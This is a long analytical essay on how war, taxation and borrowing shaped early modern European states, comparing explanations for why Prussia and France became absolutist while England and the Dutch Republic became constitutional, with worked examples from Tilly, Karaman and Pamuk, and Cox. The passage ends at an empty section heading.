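Taxes come in over years, but an army needs money at once, so rulers borrowed. A medieval king's loan was a personal debt that his heir might refuse to honour. In September 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5% interest. The city government administered the loan and paid the interest from revenues raised in the capital. Lenders were now dealing with an institution that would outlive the king, but they still depended on the Crown to leave those revenues alone. The Crown did not always do so, and Tilly notes that missed payments helped turn wealthy Parisians against it in the Fronde.

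By 1595 the French royal debt had reached 300 million francs. When Louis XIV died in 1715 it was about 3 billion, or some eighteen years of royal revenue. Part of the increase reflects a currency that had lost much of its silver, but the burden was still crushing:

3,000 ÷ 18 ≈ 167 million francs of revenue a year.

At 5%, interest on the whole debt would have taken 150 million of that. The regency that followed wrote off part of the debt. England began its own permanent debt in 1689, backed by Parliament.

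Debt helps explain the ratchet effect, in which taxes rise during a war and do not fall back fully afterwards. The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman called it the "displacement effect". Suppose a government collects 10 million a year in peacetime and 20 million during a war, and finishes the war owing 4 million a year in interest. Even if it disbands every regiment it raised for the war, it needs 14 million a year. It also still has the tax collectors it hired during the war, and taxpayers are used to paying more. When the next war begins, taxes rise from 14 million instead of 10 million.

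Tilly's most striking figures come from the Napoleonic Wars, when British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income and reached almost three times the French level. But wartime taxes did not always last. In 1816 the House of Commons abolished the wartime income tax against the government's wishes. Interest on the debt kept revenue far above its prewar level, but taxes fell as a share of national income as the economy grew during the nineteenth century.

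### Revenue across Europe

A single country may be unrepresentative, so *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe* (Karaman and Pamuk, 2013) assembles tax records from twelve states between 1500 and 1800. The figures cover the net money that reached each central treasury and exclude loans, according to the paper's online appendix. To compare countries with different currencies, populations and wages, the paper divides revenue per person by the daily wage of an unskilled labourer. A score of 10 means the treasury received the equivalent of ten days' unskilled wages per inhabitant each year.

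In the early sixteenth century, few states scored above 5. By the late eighteenth century they had moved far apart.

| State | Change in total revenue, measured in silver | Days' wages per person, late 18th century |
|---|---|---|
| England | More than 60-fold from the early 16th century | 10–20 |
| France | More than 15-fold over the same period | 10–20 |
| Austria | More than 20-fold from the mid-16th century | 10–20 |
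| Dutch Republic | Fourfold in the 17th and 18th centuries | More than 20 |
| Ottoman Empire | Only slightly higher in the 1780s than in the 1560s | Less than 5 |

Karaman and Pamuk found that windfalls requiring little administration, such as silver from the colonies, explain little of the increase in revenue. American silver never supplied more than a quarter of the Spanish treasury's revenue, and the share of customs in English revenue fell from 31% to 26% between the late seventeenth and late eighteenth centuries.

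They then found that a state's revenue rose in decades when it was fighting larger wars. Each additional annual casualty per thousand inhabitants went with roughly two more days' wages in tax. But the average in their data was only 0.15 casualties per thousand, which implies about a third of a day's wages. Urban growth had a larger effect. An increase in the urban share of the population from 10% to 20% went with three to five more days' wages. The comparison probably understates the effect of war, because their method removes changes that affected all of Europe at once, including military reforms that countries copied from one another.

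War tended to raise revenue most under representative governments in urban, commercial economies and under authoritarian governments in rural ones.

### When war built states

War was common in medieval Europe too, without producing large tax administrations. In Gennaioli and Voth's model of why this changed after 1500, two rulers decide how far to centralise taxation, which means buying off or fighting the local lords who control it. If war breaks out, the winner takes the loser's revenue. For rulers with equal populations, the chance that the one with revenue R beats the one with revenue r is:

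R^λ ÷ (R^λ + r^λ)

λ measures how much the outcome of a war depends on money. Suppose one ruler collects 30 and the other 10. If we ignore what the war destroys, the winner ends up with 40.

| λ | Richer ruler's chance of winning | Richer ruler's average revenue after a war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 |
| 1 | 75% | 30 |
| 2 | 90% | 36 |

When λ is 0, the richer ruler loses 10 on average by fighting. His money mainly makes him an attractive target, so he has little reason to collect more. When λ is 2, the richer ruler gains from war and the poorer ruler is at a disadvantage. If the poorer ruler's country is so divided that centralising taxes would be very expensive, he may sensibly stop competing.

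Even a moderate value of λ is not enough for war to build states. For two identical countries, the revenue that each ruler chooses, relative to a world without war, is:

1 + (θ ÷ 4) × (λ − 3)

where θ is the probability of war. If θ is 0.5 and λ is 1, each collects 25% less than in peace, because he expects to lose part of the benefit to a conqueror. Only when λ exceeds 3 does the threat of war make both rulers collect more.

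Gennaioli and Voth examined 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800 to see whether money became more important in war. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, and a larger revenue advantage did not help it. After 1650, the richer side usually won, and a larger revenue advantage improved its chances. They also ranked countries by how divided they were, using the number of separate states on their territory in 1300, their area and their ethnic mix. Before 1650, tax pressure fell in 12.5% of the fifty-year periods for divided countries and in none for cohesive ones. After 1650, it fell in 33% of the periods for divided countries and 12.5% for cohesive ones. England and Prussia, both fairly cohesive, raised taxes most as money became more decisive. Poland hardly responded, and its neighbours eventually partitioned it.

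The evidence for a change in 1650 is weaker than the graphs suggest. The estimated effect of money is 0.45 for the earlier period, based on only 38 battles, and 0.62 for the later period, but the margins of error are so wide that the true effects could easily be the same. Gennaioli and Voth say they are testing whether the correlations fit their theory, not measuring the causal effects of military technology and internal divisions.

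Causation may also run the other way, since a ruler with a full treasury may start more wars. Gennaioli and Voth try to address this by using wars among a country's neighbours, which its own treasury is less likely to have caused. They again find that war is associated with higher revenue. This method assumes that a neighbour's war affects taxes only through the danger of being drawn in, but it might also disrupt trade. In their test on tax pressure, neighbours' wars were also a poor predictor of a country's own wars.

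In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017), Scott Abramson mapped the states of Europe between 1100 and 1790 and found that small ones continued to thrive as armies grew, especially where towns had become rich. To test whether towns were the cause, he used changes in climate that affected how many people an area could feed, and concluded that urban growth did produce small independent states. His findings count strongly against the idea that cannon and large armies made big states inevitable. They are weaker evidence against Gennaioli and Voth, who treat a large territory as an obstacle to taxation and find no large state with high revenue per person. A rich city could tax trade cheaply and hire soldiers, but many of the German states that survived until 1790 were neither rich nor strong. They owed their survival more to the Holy Roman Empire's laws and the rivalry of their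 larger neighbours.

Latin America provides a test outside Europe. Its wars after independence left weak states, and the sociologist Miguel Angel Centeno found in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that governments had paid for the wars with foreign loans, customs duties and newly printed money, so they never had to build an administration that could tax landowners. Chile, for example, won the War of the Pacific against Peru and Bolivia (1879–1883) and took their nitrate deposits. It lived on export duties for decades, which gave it less reason to tax its citizens, and it reduced taxes at home.

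Centeno also points out that the region's elites were divided and often feared the people below them more than a foreign enemy. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* lists other conditions under which scholars have proposed that war builds states, including a government that is already fairly capable and a population dense enough to make territory worth defending. European rulers also borrowed and taxed trade, but their wars lasted so long that most eventually had to tax their subjects more heavily.

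### Japan: disarming without a foreign enemy

Japan disarmed much of its population and then had little foreign war for more than two centuries. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who was completing the country's unification, ordered farmers to surrender their swords, spears and guns. He promised to use the metal for nails and bolts in a temple for a giant Buddha. In 1615 the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that replaced his family's rule, limited each lord to one castle. Lords also had to spend part of their time in Edo, the shogun's capital, and leave their families there as hostages.

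The shogun nevertheless taxed only a small part of the country. *Asia's little divergence* (Sng and Moriguchi, 2014) reports that he held 15% of Japan's arable land, while some 260 lords governed most of the rest and kept their own tax revenues. He could demand services from them, but not a regular tax. In 1722 one shogun asked the lords for rice worth 1% of their lands' rated output and let them spend less time in Edo in return, but he dropped the arrangement within a decade.

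Within his own lands the shogun was an effective tax collector. Sng and Moriguchi estimate that he took more than 15% of income there, while the Chinese emperor took at most 2% across his empire. They attribute much of the gap to distance. The shogun needed only 40 to 50 local magistrates, who reported directly to his government, but the emperor had about 1,500 and could not watch them closely. He kept taxes low because corrupt officials were already taking so much that higher taxes might have caused a revolt. But if income was spread in proportion to farmland, the shogun's revenue as a share of all Japanese income was only:

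0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, or about 2%.

Central taxation in Japan therefore covered a limited area, but it was not light where it applied. Tokugawa rule shows that a government can tax and administer its own lands well without a foreign enemy, although Japanese lords had developed much of this administration during the civil wars before 1600. In peacetime, the shogun had no pressing reason to extend it to the whole country.

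The shogun also let the lords keep their samurai instead of absorbing their armies into his own. His weak taxation may have resulted from this incomplete disarmament as much as from the absence of foreign enemies. American warships arrived in 1853, and by the 1860s both the shogun's supporters and his opponents wanted a unified government. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2016), in *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence*, attribute this shared aim to the Western threat. The lords' armies overthrew the shogunate in 1868. The new government abolished the domains in 1871, and in 1873 it introduced conscription and a national land tax. Japan had thus disarmed its lords and begun to tax the whole country within about twenty years of the ships' arrival, which suggests that the two changes were connected.

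China faced Western powers too, but became less centralised. During the Taiping Rebellion (1850–1864), the imperial court let provincial leaders raise their own armies and gave them more control over taxes. It never fully reversed these concessions, and warlords divided the country after the dynasty fell in 1912. Koyama and colleagues attribute the difference to size and geography. Japan could pool its resources against a threat from the sea, while China had to defend a long coast against Western navies and an inland frontier against Russia, which was hard to do from one centre.

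The Ottoman Empire had strong enemies but left its tax collectors armed. Karaman and Pamuk describe provincial notables who farmed taxes and used their own armed retinues to collect the money and bargain with the sultan. The treasury's share of what taxpayers paid fell from 46% in 1527–1528 to 25% in 1661–1662. Repeated defeats by Austria and Russia then persuaded the government to build a new army. In 1826, Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the janissaries, the old infantry corps that had resisted reform. He also suppressed uprisings by provincial notables. Central revenue rose more than fifteenfold between the 1780s and the First World War, helped by railways and new methods of administration.

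The first half of premise 3 therefore needs qualifying. Disarming domestic rivals removed people who could keep taxes for themselves or resist paying them, but it was not enough to make a ruler build a national tax system. Rulers usually built one when they also faced a dangerous foreign enemy, could not get enough money elsewhere, and governed a country cohesive enough to tax from the centre.

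## Why some militarised states became absolutist and others constitutional

By the middle of the eighteenth century, Britain and Prussia had both disarmed their nobles. Both collected heavy taxes through salaried officials and fought in the great European wars. But the British king needed Parliament's consent to levy a tax or keep a peacetime army, while the Prussian king did both on his own authority. Anyone who relies on premise 3, that the monopoly on force brought rights "in time", therefore has to explain why the British king faced enforceable limits and the Prussian king did not.

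Military pressure alone cannot explain why some states became absolutist and others constitutional, because nearly every ruler faced it. The French army had about 125,000 men during the Thirty Years War. By 1700 it had 340,000, according to Macmillan's *Warfare and the Growth of Army Size*, and other powers soon followed. Stasavage observes in *Inventing a State* that social scientists have used military competition to explain the formation of European states for a century or more. To explain why the resulting governments differed, they have had to add a factor that varied between countries.

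### Who taxed and who spent

An absolutist monarch raises taxes and keeps an army without the regular consent of a representative assembly. In a constitutional state, an assembly and courts hold enforceable powers over taxes, the army and the law.

Most western European kingdoms of 1500 were between absolutism and constitutional rule. *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato, 2025) calls them crown-and-parliament states. An assembly could refuse an extraordinary tax, but the king decided how to spend whatever it granted, and no assembly had the right to audit him. Members who voted money to defend a border might find that the king had spent it on a siege in Italy, so they were reluctant to vote much. This deadlock became more dangerous as war became more expensive. It could be broken if the king took over the power to tax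 or the assembly took over the power to spend.

Cox and colleagues followed 101 territories in nine monarchies. By 1789 more than half had become absolutist and a tenth had come under parliamentary control. The rest, mostly on the edges of their monarchies, still divided the two powers between monarch and assembly. A king was one person with money and patronage who could take on his provinces one at a time, whereas the members of an assembly had to run personal risks for a right they all shared. War made kings more likely to try to cut an assembly's power over taxes. If a monarch had been fighting abroad for ten unbroken years, the yearly chance of an attempt was 3.6 percentage points higher than if he had been at peace. A yearly chance of 3.6% comes to about 31% over a decade.

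Assemblies gained control of spending in only four places before 1800: the northern Netherlands, England, Ireland and Scotland. These changes followed the Dutch revolt against Spain and the English revolution of 1688–1689. As far as Cox and colleagues could find, no king permanently gave up control of spending without substantial force.

Absolute kings could get less done than their legal position implied, and they still bargained with their subjects. All but one of the absolutist monarchies in the sample let provincial assemblies or towns control part of the spending in return for war money. In seventeenth-century Castile, subjects openly evaded conscription with the formula that they would obey the king's order but not comply with it. *The Limits of Royal Authority* (1999), a history reviewed in Gorski's *Beyond Marx and Hintze* (2001), explains that they could do this because so many councils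 and courts held royal warrants that nobody could be sure which of them spoke for the king.

### Frontiers and the cost of war

The German historian Otto Hintze gave the simplest explanation in *Military Organization and the Organization of the State* (1906). A country with exposed land frontiers needs a large standing army, which a king can also send to collect taxes from people who refuse to pay. An island can rely on a navy, which is of little use for collecting taxes inland.

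England is his best case. The sea also made defence cheap, because private ships could do much of the fighting. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018) reports that England spent an average of £55,000 a year on its naval forces during its war with Spain between 1585 and 1603. Spain spent about 10 million ducats on the Armada of 1588 alone. At four ducats to the pound:

10,000,000 ÷ 4 = £2.5 million, or about 45 years of English naval spending.

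Hintze's explanation fits the Dutch Republic and Poland-Lithuania poorly. Spanish and French armies repeatedly crossed the Dutch Republic's land frontier, but it never became an absolute monarchy. Poland-Lithuania lay on an open plain among powerful neighbours, and its nobles kept the king weak. Even in England, the sea gave no protection against an army already in the country. Parliament controlled taxes and spending after the civil war, but lost that control in 1653 to its own general, Oliver Cromwell.

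In *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992), Brian Downing focused more on who paid for the army than on where the frontier lay. He argued that much of late medieval Europe already had the beginnings of constitutional government, such as assemblies, chartered towns and customary law. In Scandinavia, militiamen approved motions at the local assembly by raising their javelins. Downing thought these institutions survived unless a ruler had to coerce his own population into paying for a modern army. A ruler with natural defences, rich allies, foreign plunder or good credit could avoid this.

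His best case is Brandenburg-Prussia. For generations, the estates of Brandenburg, an assembly of nobles and towns, had audited the ruler's accounts and collected the taxes they approved. The ruler, Frederick William, was an elector, one of the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor. In the Recess of 1653, he persuaded the estates to grant him 530,000 thalers over six years for a small standing army. In return, he confirmed the nobles' privileges, including their power over the peasants on their land.

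Two years later, war between Sweden and Poland drew Brandenburg in, and the elector asked the estates for more money. They refused. According to Merchants and Mechanics, he then claimed the right to tax without their approval and sent soldiers the estates had paid for to collect the money. In 1662 he took troops into Königsberg, in East Prussia, and arrested Hieronymus Roth, a leader of the city's resistance, who died in prison sixteen years later. By 1672 the General War Commissariat, the office that supplied the army, had its own taxes and its own officials in every province. In 1760 one Prussian in 14 was serving in the military, compared with one in 86 in France.

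The Prussian nobles got something in return for what they lost. Most of them had small, poor estates and were glad of a salary as officers or officials. They also kept their power over the peasants, who lost nearly all their rights.

Downing's explanation is weaker for the Dutch Republic and eighteenth-century Britain, because both taxed their own people heavily. Relative to wages, central revenue per person in late eighteenth-century Britain was in the same range as in absolutist Austria and Prussia, and in the Dutch Republic it was higher. Britain had help from allies, and in the first decade of the century England had just over a fifth as many soldiers as France, which had 400,000. British governments also borrowed through the Bank of England, but they paid the interest from taxes collected at home. Downing could reply that coercion matters rather than the amount of tax, but he would then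 have to explain why some taxpayers agreed to pay so much.

Karaman and Pamuk tested a claim close to Downing's, that authoritarian governments were better than constitutional ones at turning war into revenue, and found no clear difference. This does not refute Downing, who was explaining which assemblies survived. The finding that war encouraged kings to attack assemblies' tax powers supports his argument.

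### Assemblies, towns and lenders

Ertman (1997), in *Birth of the leviathan*, asked separately whether an assembly limited the king and whether officials treated their posts as property, which he calls patrimonial administration. He thought Downing had conflated the two questions. France and Spain were absolutist and patrimonial, while the German states were absolutist and bureaucratic. Britain was constitutional and bureaucratic. Poland and Hungary were constitutional and patrimonial.

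Ertman attributed whether a state became absolutist or constitutional to its local government. According to adambrown.info's reading notes, *Ertman birth of the leviathan*, members of a two-chamber assembly came from districts where nobles, clergy and local assemblies were used to working together, so they could organise resistance to a king. In a three-chamber assembly, the nobles, clergy and townsmen sat apart and few members had the support of a territory, so a king could play one group against another. Ertman attributed the type of administration to when sustained military competition began. Rulers who faced it before 1450 found few trained lawyers to employ and gave offices to powerful families, who kept them. Rulers who first faced it later could hire university graduates.

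England and Poland both had two-chamber parliaments with strong local roots, and both parliaments limited their kings. Ertman's argument about timing fits these two countries badly, because England entered the competition early but developed a bureaucracy, while Poland entered late and did not. He has to explain these results by the influence of the parliaments themselves, and Karaman and Pamuk note that he also cites capable rulers and foreign invasions. With so many causes available, it is hard to think of a country that could have proved him wrong. He has no chapter on the Dutch Republic.

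Tilly changed his account in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) to allow for different routes to an army. Where there were few towns, wealth consisted of land and labour, and rulers and armed landlords took it from the peasants and bargained over the proceeds. Where there were many rich towns, rulers had to make contracts with owners of capital, and could hire what they needed with a small administration. The theory most obviously fits the Dutch Republic. Prussia and Poland are the hardest cases for it, because both were rural but ended up with opposite regimes. France and England are also hard cases, because Tilly placed both between the two extremes.

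Karaman and Pamuk's answer is that a regime had to suit the economy. For each additional annual war casualty per thousand people, they estimate that a state with a representative assembly raised this many more days' wages per person than an authoritarian one:

−13.18 + 164.27 × U

U is the share of the population living in towns of at least 10,000 people. The result is zero when U is about 8%. At 15%, a low figure for the Dutch Republic, the assembly brings in 11.5 days more. Austria in the Thirty Years War had an urban share of about 2.2% and lost roughly 0.4 people per thousand a year:

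(−13.18 + 164.27 × 0.022) × 0.4 ≈ −3.8 days.

By this estimate, Austria's assemblies cost its treasury nearly four days' wages per inhabitant each year. The difference between the regimes is statistically clear only when the urban share is below 5.2% or above 10.7%. The formula describes how well each regime paid for war, not how it arose, but it suggests why a parliament might have weakened the Polish state and strengthened the Dutch one.

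*States of Credit* (Stasavage, 2011) explains why some assemblies made it easier for states to borrow. An assembly reassures lenders only if it meets often enough to watch how the ruler spends the money, and slow travel made frequent meetings difficult in a large country. Its members must also want the lenders repaid. Both conditions held in Holland, the richest Dutch province, where the towns were close together and the wealthy men who ran them also bought the province's bonds. England fits this explanation less well, because it was much larger and landowners dominated its Parliament. In Poland, which was larger still, the parliament survived for centuries without making the state creditworthy, so Stasavage's argument explains cheap credit better than it explains why assemblies survived.

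### Five states compared

The table compares the explanations with the regimes that five states had in 1750. "Partly" means that an explanation accounts for a state's regime only in combination with another cause.

| Explanation | Brandenburg-Prussia (absolutist) | France (absolutist) | England (constitutional) | Dutch Republic (constitutional) | Poland-Lithuania (constitutional, for nobles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
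| Land or sea frontier | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fails | Fails |
| Coercing the population to pay for war | Fits | Fits | Partly: high taxes, but by consent | Partly: high taxes, but by consent | Fits: nobles refused to pay |
| Local roots of the assembly | Fits | Fits | Fits | Not covered | Fits |
| Coercion or capital | Fits | Unclear | Unclear | Fits | Fails |
| Distance and merchant lenders | Fits | Fits | Partly | Fits | Fails |

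After the Estates-General granted a tax for the army in 1439, French kings kept collecting it without asking again. The Thirty Years War brought a sharper break. With Spanish armies on several frontiers in 1634, the government increased military spending by two-thirds in one year and imposed new taxes and forced loans. Intendants collected them, sometimes with soldiers, and took over tax cases from the regular courts. After the Fronde, the assemblies were almost powerless.

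But the French elite could still refuse the Crown. Judges and treasurers owned their offices, and the law courts and several provincial assemblies had survived. In 1752, a year without a major war, the army and navy took 42% of the budget and interest on debt took 21%. When the Crown later tried to end the nobles' tax exemptions, the nobles and the courts openly opposed it. By 1789 Louis XVI had an overwhelming army but could not borrow enough to keep his government going, and he had to summon the Estates-General for the first time since 1614. A review of Downing's book in Chronicles quotes his view that "fissures and weaknesses" in French absolutism had undone it.

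The Dutch Republic had no single ruler to restrain. Each of its seven provinces voted its own contribution to the common budget, and Holland paid more than half. Even the navy belonged to separate provincial admiralties. The naval historian Rodger points out that this system worked very differently in practice than in theory, although to many observers at the time a state with such divided authority seemed unfit to survive.

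Holland's money did not fully protect it from the army's commander, William II of Orange. In 1650, when the province wanted to disband more troops, William arrested six of its leading politicians and marched on Amsterdam. The city shut its gates but then gave way. William died of smallpox that November, and Holland left his office vacant for more than twenty years. Had he lived, the Dutch Republic might be a weaker example of what taxpayers can achieve.

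In Poland-Lithuania the nobles kept their arms and a veto. They elected the king, and great landowners had private troops. From 1652 a single member of parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, a right known as the *liberum veto*. During the reign of Augustus III (1733–1763), only one session passed any laws. A settlement of 1717 limited the state's army to a nominal 24,000 men, while its neighbours had several times as many.

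English merchants and landowners eventually agreed to higher taxes in exchange for control over spending, but the Polish nobility made no such deal. Karaman and Pamuk argue that this was because Polish landowners, who lived off estates worked by serfs and controlled the serfs by force, had more to fear from a strong central army than to gain from one. Russia, Prussia and Austria took part of the country in 1772. In 1791 reformers abolished the veto that let a single member of parliament block legislation, and Russia invaded the following year. Further partitions in 1793 and 1795 took the rest of the country.

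Poland's armed nobles could not defend the country together, which gives some support to premise 1, that order is fragile where several powers hold decisive arms. Poland also shows that a strong right to refuse can be fatal to a state if the people who hold it have no reason ever to agree.

### Why rulers granted rights

Tilly argued in his 1985 essay that when ordinary people resisted war and taxation vigorously, rulers conceded "guarantees of rights, representative institutions, courts of appeal". These concessions limited what rulers could do later, because opponents could go to court, refuse a tax in the assembly, or withdraw credit and expertise.

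A ruler will make such a concession when agreement leaves him better off than force. Suppose that landowners will pay 100 if the ruler accepts limits on his power that he values at 25, so agreement is worth 75 to him. By force he could collect 95, but he would spend 30 on soldiers and keep only 65, so he accepts the limits. Once the landowners have paid for a standing army, using it against them might cost only 15 more. Force would then leave him with 80, and he would no longer accept the limits. Merchants offering the same terms can hide their money or move to another city, so force would bring in only 60 from them, and he would still do better to agree.

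| Taxpayers | Agreement | Force, without a standing army | Force, with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowners | 75 | 95 − 30 = 65 | 95 − 15 = 80 |
| Merchants | 75 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 60 − 15 = 45 |

The numbers are invented, but the landowners' row matches events in Brandenburg between 1653 and 1660. The elector bargained with the estates while he needed them to pay for an army, and stopped once he had one. He would have kept bargaining with merchants, because an army cannot easily seize wealth that its owners can hide or move. The calculation also omits the chance that soldiers will refuse to act against taxpayers, which would make force less attractive in both rows.

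Refusing a ruler's demands was not enough if those who refused were isolated. Tilly noted that the many popular rebellions under the Tudors changed English institutions much less than the revolution of 1640, when much of the gentry turned against Charles I. Wayne te Brake, another historian Gorski reviews, found a similar pattern across Europe. Local self-government usually grew stronger where ordinary people and local rulers joined forces against a distant monarch, as in the Dutch revolt. The elite gained where local rulers sided with the monarch against ordinary people, as in the German peasants' revolt of 1525. Rulers therefore tended to concede rights to groups that had something to withhold. In Poland, for example, nobles had extensive rights while their serfs had almost none.

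Rulers who did not depend on their subjects for money or arms had less reason to make concessions to them. Karaman and Pamuk cite research suggesting that American silver made Spanish kings less dependent on the Cortes, the Castilian assembly. Tilly made the same point about many twentieth-century states that received their weapons and training from a foreign patron. The armies of these states had never had to bargain with the population for supplies, and were far more powerful than any other organisation in the country.

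How a ruler governs therefore depends little on his monopoly on force and more on where he gets his resources. The second half of premise 3 is also wrong about the order of events in the constitutional states. England's parliament could refuse taxes long before the Tudors disarmed the nobility, and the settlement of 1689 strengthened that existing power. In Brandenburg and France, by contrast, assemblies lost power while the ruler's army grew. Some of the institutions in these states did not come from war at all. *New Perspectives on State Formation* describes the political scientist Anna Grzymała-Busse's argument that European rulers copied their methods of taxation, courts and petition procedures from the medieval Church.

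Five states are very few for choosing among five explanations, especially since the theorists all knew how each case had ended. The 101 territories add less evidence than their number suggests, because about four-fifths of them belonged to France or Spain and so shared their monarchs' wars. Cox and colleagues also left out Poland, reasoning that an elected king was in a weaker bargaining position and could not pass new powers to his heirs. Their coding is open to dispute too, since they count Sweden as absolutist from 1680, while Karaman and Pamuk class it as representative from 1650 to 1799.

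The five states also affected one another's development. A Dutch army landed in England in 1688 and made the 1689 settlement possible, and Prussia's army helped to end Poland's independence.

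## How a ruler with the only army was bound

Once a ruler has disarmed everyone else, nobody in his kingdom can force him to keep his word, as the Huguenots found when Louis XIV ended their toleration in 1685. Others can rely on such a ruler's promise only if it is a credible commitment, meaning that breaking it would leave him worse off than keeping it. After 1688, lenders and taxpayers gradually came to trust the promises of English kings, even though these kings commanded larger armies than James II had.

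### A loan in two steps

Suppose lenders can advance a king 100 for one year at 8%. If they do, he decides a year later whether to pay the 108 he owes. Defaulting saves him 108, so he repays only if the penalty for defaulting would be worse for him than paying. The lenders can work this out in advance. If they expect a smaller penalty, they won't lend, even if the king sincerely means to repay.

One penalty needs no court or parliament, since a king who defaults may find that nobody lends to him again. Say that being able to borrow is worth 12 a year to him, and that he values each year at 95% of the year before. All his future borrowing is then worth:

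12 × (0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 228.

This is more than 108, so he repays. But if he is losing a war and may lose his throne, he might value each year at only 80% of the year before:

12 × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 48.

The ruler now gains 60 by defaulting, and only an extra penalty of more than 60 will stop him. The numbers are invented, but North and Weingast (1989) use this reasoning in *Constitutions and Commitment* to explain why reputation did not make early modern kings reliable borrowers. Kings needed loans most in wartime, when they had the least reason to care about future loans.

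The Stuart kings had repeatedly failed to repay lenders on time. In 1617 James I raised about £96,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. He then stopped paying interest, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, points out that he exempted loans Parliament had authorised, which lenders remembered.

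### The invasion of 1688

By 1688 James II had a standing army of more than 30,000 men. Parliament had granted him most of his revenue for life, so he could pay them without asking again. The Crown had issued new charters to many boroughs to keep its opponents out of Parliament. Of the 104 members these boroughs elected in the mid-1680s, only one belonged to the Whigs, the party that had tried to exclude James from the throne. No English noble had armed followers who could fight the king's regiments.

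James's opponents therefore sought help abroad. William of Orange, the leading figure in the Dutch Republic and James's son-in-law, landed in Devon on 5 November 1688 with about 15,000 soldiers. James had more men, but several of his senior officers went over to William, including John Churchill, the future Duke of Marlborough. Most regiments stayed obedient, but James no longer trusted them. He retreated to London and fled to France in December. Dutch troops were guarding London when an assembly met there and offered the crown to William and his wife Mary.

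North and Weingast write that England might have developed as France and Spain did if the Crown had had a standing army. That is plausible for the 1640s, when Charles I had none, but his son James II had one in 1688. It failed him because some of its commanders would not fight for him and because his monopoly on force did not extend overseas.

William now had the most reliable army in England and could have been tempted to rule as James had. But he could not risk quarrelling with the people who had just made him king. He wanted English money for his war against Louis XIV, and in March 1689 James landed in Ireland with French help.

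### The devices of 1689 and after

Parliament had tried simply declaring its rights in the Petition of Right of 1628, but Charles I ignored it. The settlement after 1688 gave particular people ways to penalize the king for breaking his promises.

The *Bill of Rights* of 1689 complained of James's peacetime army, and its sixth clause made any such army illegal "unless it be with consent of parliament" (reprinted in the Modern History Sourcebook). Cox thinks the clause served as a warning, because a king who meant to coerce Parliament would have to break the law early in his preparations, giving his opponents time to organise. No court could have stopped a king who marched on Westminster, so enforcement depended on the gentry who led the county militias and on army officers who might refuse to take part. The ban applied only to England, so the king could still keep troops in Ireland.

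Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act in the spring of 1689, after a regiment at Ipswich declared for James. English law gave officers no general power to put soldiers to death for mutiny or desertion in peacetime. The act let courts-martial do so, but only for about seven months. Parliament then usually renewed it for a year at a time. If it expired, an officer who punished a deserter under military law risked prosecution in the ordinary courts. Yearly renewal guaranteed a debate about the army, but letting the act expire could not make the army dissolve. The army held together when the act lapsed for nearly four years from 1698.

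Money was a stronger hold, and Cox considers it the most important one. Parliament had granted James II the main customs duties for life. It gave them to William for six months, then for another six, then for one year, four years and five. The House of Commons could enforce its wishes by doing nothing, because the tax would expire and merchants could lawfully refuse to pay it. Cox calculates how much this threat was worth. He puts William and Mary's yearly income at £2.898 million, of which £0.692 million was permanent. If Parliament could end the rest in a year, then at a discount rate of 10% the threat was worth this share of their income:

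((2.898 − 0.692) ÷ 1.1) ÷ 2.898 ≈ 69%.

For James II the figure was 7%.

Parliament could not easily use this power during a war, because unpaid troops might lose the war. Members found it less risky to punish the king by forcing out his ministers. Over the next two decades they established that the king must act on his ministers' advice, and that Parliament could withhold money until he dismissed ministers whose advice it disliked. They also specified what each grant was for and audited the accounts more often.

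Courts gave individual taxpayers a way to resist the king. James I had dismissed his chief justice, Edward Coke, in 1616 for ruling against him. William appointed judges to serve as long as they behaved well, and the Act of Settlement of 1701 made this law for the next dynasty. A judge could then be removed only at the request of both houses of Parliament. A merchant who refused to pay an illegal tax could go before a judge whom the king could not dismiss for siding with the merchant. But judges had no soldiers, so they could protect him only while the king's officers obeyed the courts.

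Parliament and the Bank of England both protected lenders. From 1693 Parliament authorised long-term loans and set aside new taxes to pay the interest. In 1694 the subscribers to a loan of £1.2 million at 8% became the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would soon have had to stop its own payments, and the government would have lost its main source of new credit. Stasavage (2002) adds in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* that the government's own money increasingly passed through the Bank, which could withhold it after a default. This is the extra penalty of 60 in the example above. The king would suffer it immediately, whereas most of the harm from a bad reputation would come later, perhaps after his death.

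### The standing army quarrel, 1697–1699

The war with France ended in September 1697, and William hoped to keep some 30,000 soldiers. The pamphleteer John Trenchard argued that year that a standing army was incompatible with free government, because soldiers who can defeat an invader can also throw out a parliament, as Cromwell's had done. He wanted to rely on the militia instead. Daniel Defoe replied that an army could not threaten Parliament for long if Parliament paid its wages, and that a part-time militia would be no match for Louis XIV's regulars. Defoe had the better military argument, but he did not really answer Trenchard, since Parliament had paid Cromwell's soldiers too.

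In December 1697 the Commons voted to disband all the forces raised since 1680, and later provided money for about 10,000 men. William kept more than that. A year later, a newly elected House cut the army in England to 7,000, with another 12,000 in Ireland, and required every soldier to be a native-born subject, which meant sending home the Dutch guards who had come over with William in 1688. William drafted a speech of abdication, then gave way. In March 1699 he personally asked the Commons to let him keep the guards, and they refused.

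This quarrel is better evidence that the king was bound than anything in the Bill of Rights, because he badly wanted the opposite outcome and had experienced troops. He gave way because he needed the Commons to pay for whatever army he kept, and for the next war with France, which he rightly expected soon. William believed the cuts weakened him in his negotiations with Louis over the Spanish empire, and by 1702 England was at war again and recruiting.

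### Borrowing before and after 1688

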